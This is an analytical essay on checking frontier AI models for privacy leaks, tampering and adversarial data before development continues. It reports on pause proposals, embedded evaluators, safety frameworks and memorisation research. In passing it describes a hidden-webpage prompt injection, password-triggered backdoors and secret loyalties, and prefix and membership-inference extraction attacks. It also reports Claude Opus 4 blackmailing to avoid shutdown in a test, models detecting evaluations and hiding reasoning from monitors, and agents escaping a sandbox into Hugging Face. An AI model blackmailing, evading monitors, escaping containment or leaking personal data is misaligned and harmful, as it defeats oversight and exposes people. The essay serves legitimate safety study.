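# Assessing data privacy, model integrity and adversarial data before AI development continues

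## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. They write prose and software, interpret images and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, and a new generation tends to follow the last within months.

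Some people hold that AI development should slow down until someone has checked whether new models leak personal data, whether anyone has tampered with them, and whether hostile data can corrupt or misdirect them. Before development continues, they also want someone to look for social, technological and cyber consequences that nobody has planned for. What this would require depends a good deal on which step "continue" refers to, since a company takes many steps between gathering data and selling a product, and an assessment could hold up any of them.

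Data privacy concerns whether a model discloses personal information where that information does not belong. For example, someone types a neighbour's name into a chatbot, and it replies with the neighbour's private address, which was on a web page in its training data. Model integrity means that no one has changed the model, its data or its training systems secretly or without authorisation. An engineer would violate it by quietly retraining a shopping assistant to favour his brother's firm. Adversarial vulnerability is how susceptible a model is to data that an opponent has prepared, either for the model to learn from or for it to read after training. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare hotel prices, and a line of invisible text on one hotel's web page causes the assistant to forward the user's email.

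Model integrity depends partly on whether anyone has altered the model, and good records of who changed what would help greatly in finding out. Privacy and adversarial vulnerability concern what the model would do if someone probed it in the right way, so an assessor has to search for weaknesses, and failure to find a leak may only mean that the search was poor. Unplanned consequences are even harder to assess, because they also depend on what people do with the model. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray (2023) that unforeseen dangers were the main reason for seeking a moratorium on new models. He then wondered about scenarios that nobody can yet imagine, which nobody can write a test for.

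### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a review of the science that an international group of experts prepared for governments. It divides AI development into stages, though in practice the stages overlap and developers go back and forth between them.

Developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, then clean and filter the collection. Filtering removes duplicates and some harmful material, and it can reduce the amount of personal data. Before any training, inspectors could assess the collection by searching it for private records or for passages that someone planted. They would have to search a sample, since no team could read a collection of that size.

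The next step is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the data to a neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers recording these strengths are called weights. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes a mistake, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights determine how the model behaves, so anyone with a copy of them effectively has the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so just before it starts is an obvious time for a check.

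But a check at that moment cannot examine the new model, because it does not exist yet. Assessors can look at the data, the security of the computers, the developer's plan and the previous model, but they cannot test whether the new model would reveal a stranger's address. The most direct evidence about privacy or adversarial vulnerability becomes available only after the developer has taken the step in question. Testing intermediate copies of the weights during the run would provide some of this evidence earlier.

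In post-training, developers make the raw model useful by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They could add tests for leaks or hidden behaviour to the tests they already run, but each further round of training changes the weights, so earlier results may no longer apply.

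Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, web access and tools. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it. This stage matters for adversarial data because a web page can misdirect a model only if the model reads it. Testing the model without this software would therefore miss the hotel example above.

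Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Release gives other people access, either through an online service that runs on machines the developer controls or as a download of the model's weights. A developer can withdraw an online service but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so for these "open-weight" models, the assessment before release is the last one that can prevent much harm. Developers often continue fine-tuning models after release, so an assessment could also take place before each significant update.

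### Before deployment, or before continuing development

Comparisons with other industries mostly support a check before release. Padhraic Smyth, a colleague of Baldi's at Irvine, pointed out to Murray that society does not let carmakers sell new models without stringent safety testing, or drug companies sell drugs without clinical trials. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared AI with aeroplanes. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a legal power to block or reverse the release of those that fail, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*.

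A rule of this kind does not restrict development. A company whose model fails the test may not sell it, but may keep using it internally and start pretraining its successor immediately. This matters little for cars, because a prototype in a locked garage endangers few people and does not design other cars. Frontier models do something close to designing other models. AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay in which he made the June proposal. If an insider altered a model already in use at the company, that model could introduce flaws into the company's software, and conceivably into the next model, without any model being released. Outsiders would also have difficulty noticing, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the public and policymakers know particularly little about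 internally deployed systems.

Assessment before *continuing development* therefore has to happen earlier than assessment before release. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes both as separate measures. It calls for accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before deployment, and for governments to make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a completed risk assessment. The first measure would control release and the second would control pretraining, and a country could adopt either without the other.

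Within a few months, Amodei's own request had moved to earlier stages of AI development. By November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had put risk assessment first among five principles for legislation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its proposal that companies complete an assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". The proposal would also let the government block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

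That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a proposal that isn't tied to a particular stage of development. He wants developers to commit to common limits on how capable their models may become, and not to exceed them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. The news report *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next small piece of text on average (lower is better). This is plainly a demand to meet a condition before continuing, but the condition concerns the state of monitoring in general, whereas the proposal to assess privacy, integrity and adversarial data concerns each new model.

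### Slowing, delay and pause

People use "slowing," "delay" and "pause" loosely, but the terms differ greatly in meaning. Slowing lowers the pace of capability gains. A delay postpones one step, such as the start of a training run. A pause stops a class of work until some condition is met.

A delay in training need not slow AI progress much. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Its research and development continued at a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, added a delay of this sort to the group's model of AI progress, assuming that other research continued. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of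 two to three days later. Presumably researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the later training run starts with better ones.

Under a waiting period, by contrast, a company does not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would try a waiting period of 14 days. That is a third of the length of the training delay, but it would recur with each new model and interrupt the process by which models help to build their successors. If a company kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these figures are medians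 of wide distributions from a single group's model, and Lifland suspects that the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers. It seems safer to conclude that a short wait repeated with each model delays automation more than a longer, one-time delay to a single step.

Slowing also needs a baseline, because people can easily mean different things by it. Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety and whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes. He compares "pacing", the word Amodei and others prefer, to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour. On this reading, a slower pace is slower than it would otherwise have been, but may still be faster than today's. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded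 the one from November, that progress would still seem fast and that pacing does not mean halting training. Pacing therefore differs from a slowdown in which next year's models look much like this year's, which some people may expect when they hear "slow down".

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China. His pause would stop the development of more powerful models. People could keep using today's chatbots, and businesses could keep finding uses for them, as Rodriguez (2026) stresses in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

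Pauses also differ in what triggers them. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. Development therefore continues by default. The proposal to assess first and then continue reverses this default, so a missing assessment is enough to hold up development, even if the result would have been good. This is a much stronger demand, and an argument that a developer should stop after a bad result does not by itself justify it.

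### The open letter of 2023

The best-known early demand of this type is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 with which later proposals are still compared. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

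During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make any system adhering to them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, where it is the highest standard of proof, and here the burden would fall on the developer. In a footnote, the signatories cite as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which a system must not pose an unreasonable safety risk. This standard is much weaker, because a system could meet it while carrying a known risk that most people find reasonable and leaving plenty of doubt about whether it is safe.

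The letter also does not specify what should happen if the protocols are not ready after six months. In its policy brief three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute restated the demand as a pause until laboratories have such protocols in place. That pause would have no fixed length and could last a very long time.

The letter is broader and vaguer than the proposal to assess privacy, integrity and adversarial data. It calls for work to make systems robust and loyal, among other qualities, which comes close to covering adversarial vulnerability and perhaps integrity, but it does not mention personal data. Sameer Singh, another computer scientist at Irvine, shared many of the signatories' worries but did not sign. He told Murray this was primarily because the letter contained too little about concrete dangers and actionable plans. The proposal's short list of testable properties partly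 addresses his objection. Baldi signed, though he doubted that anyone could enforce a pause worldwide.

No such pause followed. Amodei now thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could learn little from them about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about it from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two would now be well spent. His objection is fair for alignment research but weaker against a test for leaked addresses, which assessors could have run on the models of 2023. By late 2026, developers were themselves delaying training.

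## What an assessment needs before it can hold up development

The result of a go/no-go assessment decides whether the next step of development or release may go ahead. The assessment has five parts: the property being assessed, the evidence about it, the threshold that the evidence must meet, the consequence of failing, and the person or body that decides. For the chatbot that gives out a neighbour's address, the property might be that the model does not disclose the home addresses of private people. The evidence might come from outside testers who make 10,000 attempts to extract one. The threshold could be zero successes, and the consequence of failing could be that the company may not use the model internally until it has retrained and retested it. The decision might be made by a regulator, or by a safety officer whom the head of product cannot overrule.

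Unless a company sets a threshold in advance, its managers will decide how many leaks are acceptable after they have seen the number, probably with a launch date already set. A failed test may also just be added to a list of known issues if the company hasn't stated what happens after a failure. thezvi raises this worry about the testing rules that Amodei wants in law, pointing out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, but that these tests don't necessarily have consequences.

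Under the proposal, AI development would wait until data privacy, model integrity and adversarial data had been assessed. The proposal does not specify what evidence is needed, what threshold applies or who decides, and most of the practical difficulty lies in these questions.

### Other kinds of check

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets people compare models, but they can't tell from a score of 92 alone whether 92 is enough. Audits have a different purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. A model could still be bad even if an auditor correctly confirmed the company's claim that it leaks an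 address in 2% of attempts.

A certificate records that something met a standard on a certain date. Certificates suit bridges better than AI models, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

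Impact assessments forecast whom a project may affect and how, often without setting a standard the project must meet. Monitoring provides the most realistic evidence, but only after the company has released the system.

Any of these can supply evidence for a go/no-go assessment without being one. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or add evidence for them. This definition does not require OpenAI to wait for the result.

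### Passing a bad model and holding back a good one

An assessor can err by passing a bad model or by holding back a good one. With the same evidence, a stricter threshold lets fewer bad models through but holds back more good ones, so reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

Adding tests also makes a sound model more likely to fail. Suppose that each of the three assessments wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, independently of the others. A sound model will then fail at least one of them about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and every additional test for unplanned consequences would raise this figure. Retakes make a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose that a test misses a bad model 10% of the time, and that the developer may make a trivial change and try again. If the attempts are independent, a bad model has about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts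 (1 − 0.9⁷). The rules therefore have to specify how many attempts a developer gets and what must change between them.

Badly designed tests can also cause false alarms. Scheming evaluations test whether a model secretly does things its developers do not want. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one widely reported test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair unless he cancelled his plan to shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly. They closed off the model's other options, for example by adding that the chief executive was unreachable on a plane.

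Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. That seems reasonable for a demonstration, but someone who wanted to delay a model on this evidence would also need to know how often the model threatens people when it has an easier way out.

### What a clean result proves

Testers often find no failures, which puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not show that it is zero. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use and the testers run *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

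With no failures in 10,000 tests, the failure rate could therefore still be 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may well be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish this. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure. Whether that many tests are worth running depends on how serious the failure is, since leaking someone's home address is much worse than writing a clumsy recipe.

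Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the model's actual use. If testers write 50 prompts and have software produce 200 variants of each, the variants of a prompt may all succeed or fail together. The evidence is then closer to 50 tests than to 10,000, and the bound is 6%. If every test is in English, the testers have learned little about failures in Welsh. And if an insider has trained the model to misbehave when it reads a particular password, random tests will almost never include that password.

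An adversary makes testing harder because he chooses the inputs. If one in a billion ordinary prompts would trigger a weakness, ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds one such prompt can use it repeatedly and post it online for others. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. If these attacks fail, testers know how much skilled effort the model withstood, but they still don't know its failure rate.

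Models can also recognise that they are in a test. *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report from LiFO, says Anthropic saw signs of this in about 13% of its automated scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025. A model that notices a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so it may look safer than it is. Models probably recognise staged-looking scenarios most easily, and scenarios about dangerous behaviour tend to look staged, so the passes that matter most to the decision may be the least trustworthy. The effect would be small if models recognised tests at random, because throwing out 1,300 of 10,000 clean tests raises the bound only from 0.030% to about 0.034%.

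More realistic tests should help. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was an evaluation, it said 65% of the time that it thought so. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes how staff at Scale, an AI data company, tried to build a similar test. The model quickly identified the early versions as tests. The staff then mixed in unrelated emails and made the incriminating ones subtler. After a few more rounds, the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned a test, though it may still have recognised one without writing so.

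### Access and levels of assurance

How good the evidence can be depends on what the assessor is allowed to examine. With black-box access, an assessor can test a model only through its inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect its internals. Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive outputs (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This works fairly well for searching for leaked addresses, but poorly for finding out whether an engineer tampered with the training data last month. To investigate tampering, the assessor would need to see records and training systems and talk to staff.

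Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly cover a single system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They consider level 2 a suitable near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is technically and organisationally feasible yet.

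For model integrity, Level 1 or 2 may be enough to catch a careless contractor or an outsider who broke in. But the company's own leaders might have given the model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. An auditor could rule this out only by ruling out deception by the company itself. Auditors cannot currently give that assurance, so a requirement that development wait for it would, taken literally, stop development.

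Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators deeper access by placing them inside the developer, typically in its offices. They would see what employees who do similar risk assessments see. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In AI, the approach has had two small trials. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which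 were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Serious concerns would go to a designated senior employee and then to the board, and later perhaps to a government body. The developer would still decide whether to take the next step.

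### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well.

Anthropic began with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations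 and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and need no approval.

Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. There are good reasons to keep customer data private, but without it METR would find it hard to check whether customers' conversations end up where they shouldn't.

Some evaluators are more independent than others. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator directly: the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

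OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four assignments concerns leaks of personal data.

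Several safety researchers complained that this fell far short of the promise. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly walking the promise back. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees,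 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The complaint seems right by the standard of Charnock and colleagues, who want assessors to have the same access as employees doing similar work. An employee can presumably read Slack and talk to colleagues without supervision. The assessors will still see training data, intermediate copies of models and monitoring records, which is much more than an API offers. thezvi welcomes the programme for this reason but says it does not fulfil the promise. He adds that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may get closer to this, because OpenAI intends to include information on how it uses test results to decide whether to release models.

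### Thresholds in developers' own policies

Developers set out their thresholds, if anywhere, in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and containing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

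Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could apparently do much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was largest for governance (20% against 75%) and smallest for the analysis and evaluation of risks (17% against 39%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed.

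The frameworks were weak on several points that matter for a go/no-go assessment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies write that they "may consider" significant actions such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which the proposal specifically asks for.

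These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their ideal comes largely from earlier work led by their co-author Siméon Campos, and a score of 18% will trouble readers less if they doubt that an AI company should resemble a nuclear operator. Companies have also revised their frameworks since then. Still, anyone can verify that a threshold is vague, and vagueness now has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

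### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

Putting a number on the threshold does not end the argument. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI. The company meets it if it observes or expects its capabilities to advance twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out this definition. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

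The estimate uses a slightly different baseline from the threshold, but the two are close enough to show the problem. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic would fail if it had to prove that it was below a factor of two, and a critic would fail if they had to prove that it was above. Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has.

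METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's own account of these risks, and found in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, covers the August report and is more favourable. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration overall.

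Outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes checking harder. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is serious, since publishing the evidence could worsen the risk under assessment. The public must then rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying only on Anthropic's.

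The review also came late for a decision about whether to continue development. It appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered, and by then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more. If continuing had required a favourable review, those training runs would have had to wait or METR would have had to work much faster.

### Safety cases

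In May, METR argued, among other criticisms, that Anthropic's conclusion did not follow from its evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it is meant to make such gaps visible. The developer has to make this argument before it can take the next step.

Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument typical of safety cases for frontier AI. Developers may argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. To show that a model will not leak addresses, for example, a developer might argue that the model never learned them because the developer removed them from the training data. The developer might also argue that a filter would catch any address in the output. An assessor can test these claims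 separately, by searching the data for addresses and by trying to get one past the filter.

There is no new model to test before pretraining, so the developer would have to base its safety case on indirect evidence and update it as the training run produced results.

OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases for training and internal use. Apollo's assignment suggests how such a case might work. The case consists of four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. If models recognise the tests, clean test results are much weaker evidence, and the case depends more on the record of internal use. But a clean record means little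 unless the monitors would have noticed an attempt. Evidence that models can hide their reasoning would therefore undermine the claims about both internal use and monitoring, and OpenAI would need to decide beforehand how much such evidence is enough to stop a training run.

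## Data privacy: what a model retains and what it discloses

A chatbot could disclose a neighbour's address in two ways. The address may have been in the training data, and the model can reproduce it from its weights. Or the model may find the address in a user's email during a task and include it in a message to someone who shouldn't have it. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the model retains personal data, whether anyone can extract that data, and whether the model passes on information it shouldn't when in use. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, and the tests for them have little in common.

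A model memorises training text when it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. The weights make some continuations more likely than others, and for some passages this is enough to reproduce the original word for word, even if the weights contain no readable copy. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised text. The usual method is a prefix attack, in which a tester gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether it continues with the original words.

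Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It relies mostly on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The attacker must already have the record and so recovers no new text, but membership itself can be sensitive. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on people with a particular disease, where showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

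### Whether models retain personal data

Researchers disagree about how much personal data language models retain, partly because a model can produce a correct email address without having memorised it. If the prompt mentions Jane Smith and the model outputs janesmith@gmail.com, it may have constructed the address from the name.

Luo, Chen and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026) that guesses of this kind explain most reported leaks. They tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) in 32 languages. The models' training data is public, so they could check what the models had seen. For each email address or phone number, they measured the longest run of characters it shared with the prompt, as a fraction of its own length. An overlap of 0 means the prompt contains none of the answer, and 1 means it contains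 all of it.

Given the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before an email address in the training data, the largest model reproduced the address in 1.08% of cases. The overlap averaged 0.90 when it succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. When the overlap was below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Phone numbers showed the same pattern, and many of the correct ones came after a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues supplied just a person's name, the models rarely found the right email address. About 80% of the addresses they did find were at Gmail or similar public providers, mostly in the form of the person's name. Eight methods of membership inference did little better than chance.

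This is good evidence that a raw count of correct answers overstates memorisation. However, the strict test can understate it, because it excludes Jane Smith's address whenever her name is in the prompt, even if the model memorised the address. Whether the model remembered or guessed also matters less to her than to a researcher. The better reason to discount such cases is that a stranger could have made the same guess without the model, so holding the model back would protect her very little.

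Maricato found much more leakage in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. He took 500 training documents that contained a real email address or telephone number, gave the model the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations. He repeated this with text from an unrelated document to exclude addresses and numbers that the model produces in any context. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model reproduced the exact address or number after the original text but not after the unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for documents made up of code or similar text and 12.1% for prose. The overall rate rose with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters to 16.6% at 6.9 billion.

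The two results conflict less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues took the model's single most likely answer, whereas Maricato allowed 32 attempts. The models were also trained on different collections of text. The unrelated prefix in Maricato's control removes the whole context, including helpful cues, so the control alone cannot distinguish a memorised address from a good guess based on the owner's name. A stricter test would combine the two methods and add similar documents that the model never trained on, to measure how often it guesses correctly.

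Maricato's more important finding for an assessment is that averages can hide leaks. In a fair comparison, sampling from the model added no significant information about which documents were in the training data beyond what a simple classifier could infer from their text. An assessor who looked only at this average would have passed a model that gives out contact details from 83 of 500 documents. His paper is a single-author preprint, and Pythia is small and old by 2026 standards. Frontier models are far larger, which probably increases memorisation, but they also undergo post-training and often have filters, which may reduce what users see. The public evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger.

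### Whether a model leaks when nobody is trying

Prefix attacks measure what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract its training data. Most users don't try to do this, so a developer might reasonably object that the attacks exaggerate the danger. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, June 2026) compares the ability to leak with the tendency to do so, using the same models and training data for both.

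They used three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and searched the training data for every passage the models wrote. The inputs ranged from no prompt at all, through everyday sentences and sentences on topics close to the training data, to the first 50 tokens of a training document. They then counted how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text:

| Input | Outputs with a long copied passage |
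|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence close to the training topics | 1.4–2.8% |
| Beginning of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences therefore produced much less copied text than the attack did. Surprisingly, generation without a prompt (last row) copied about as much as the attack, or more, in three of four combinations of model and training data. Most of the copied text was harmless, such as software licences, code and templates, but some of the long passages occurred only once in the training data.

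Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison in a score, *p*/(*p* + *c*), where *p* is the amount of copying without an attack and *c* the amount under attack. The score alone is a poor basis for a go/no-go assessment, because a model that copies 1% of the time in both settings gets the same 0.5 as one that copies 40% of the time in both. They warn about this limitation and say that their method does not test compliance with privacy law. The method covers only models without post-training and counts all copied text, not just personal data.

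An assessor needs to measure both a model's tendency to leak personal data and its ability to do so. The tendency better predicts what will happen to ordinary users, while the ability matters if someone with a grudge is looking for a particular person. The ability deserves more emphasis for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can neither see the attack nor stop it.

### Differential privacy

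All the tests so far can find leaks but cannot rule them out. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces. Call the procedure *A*, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

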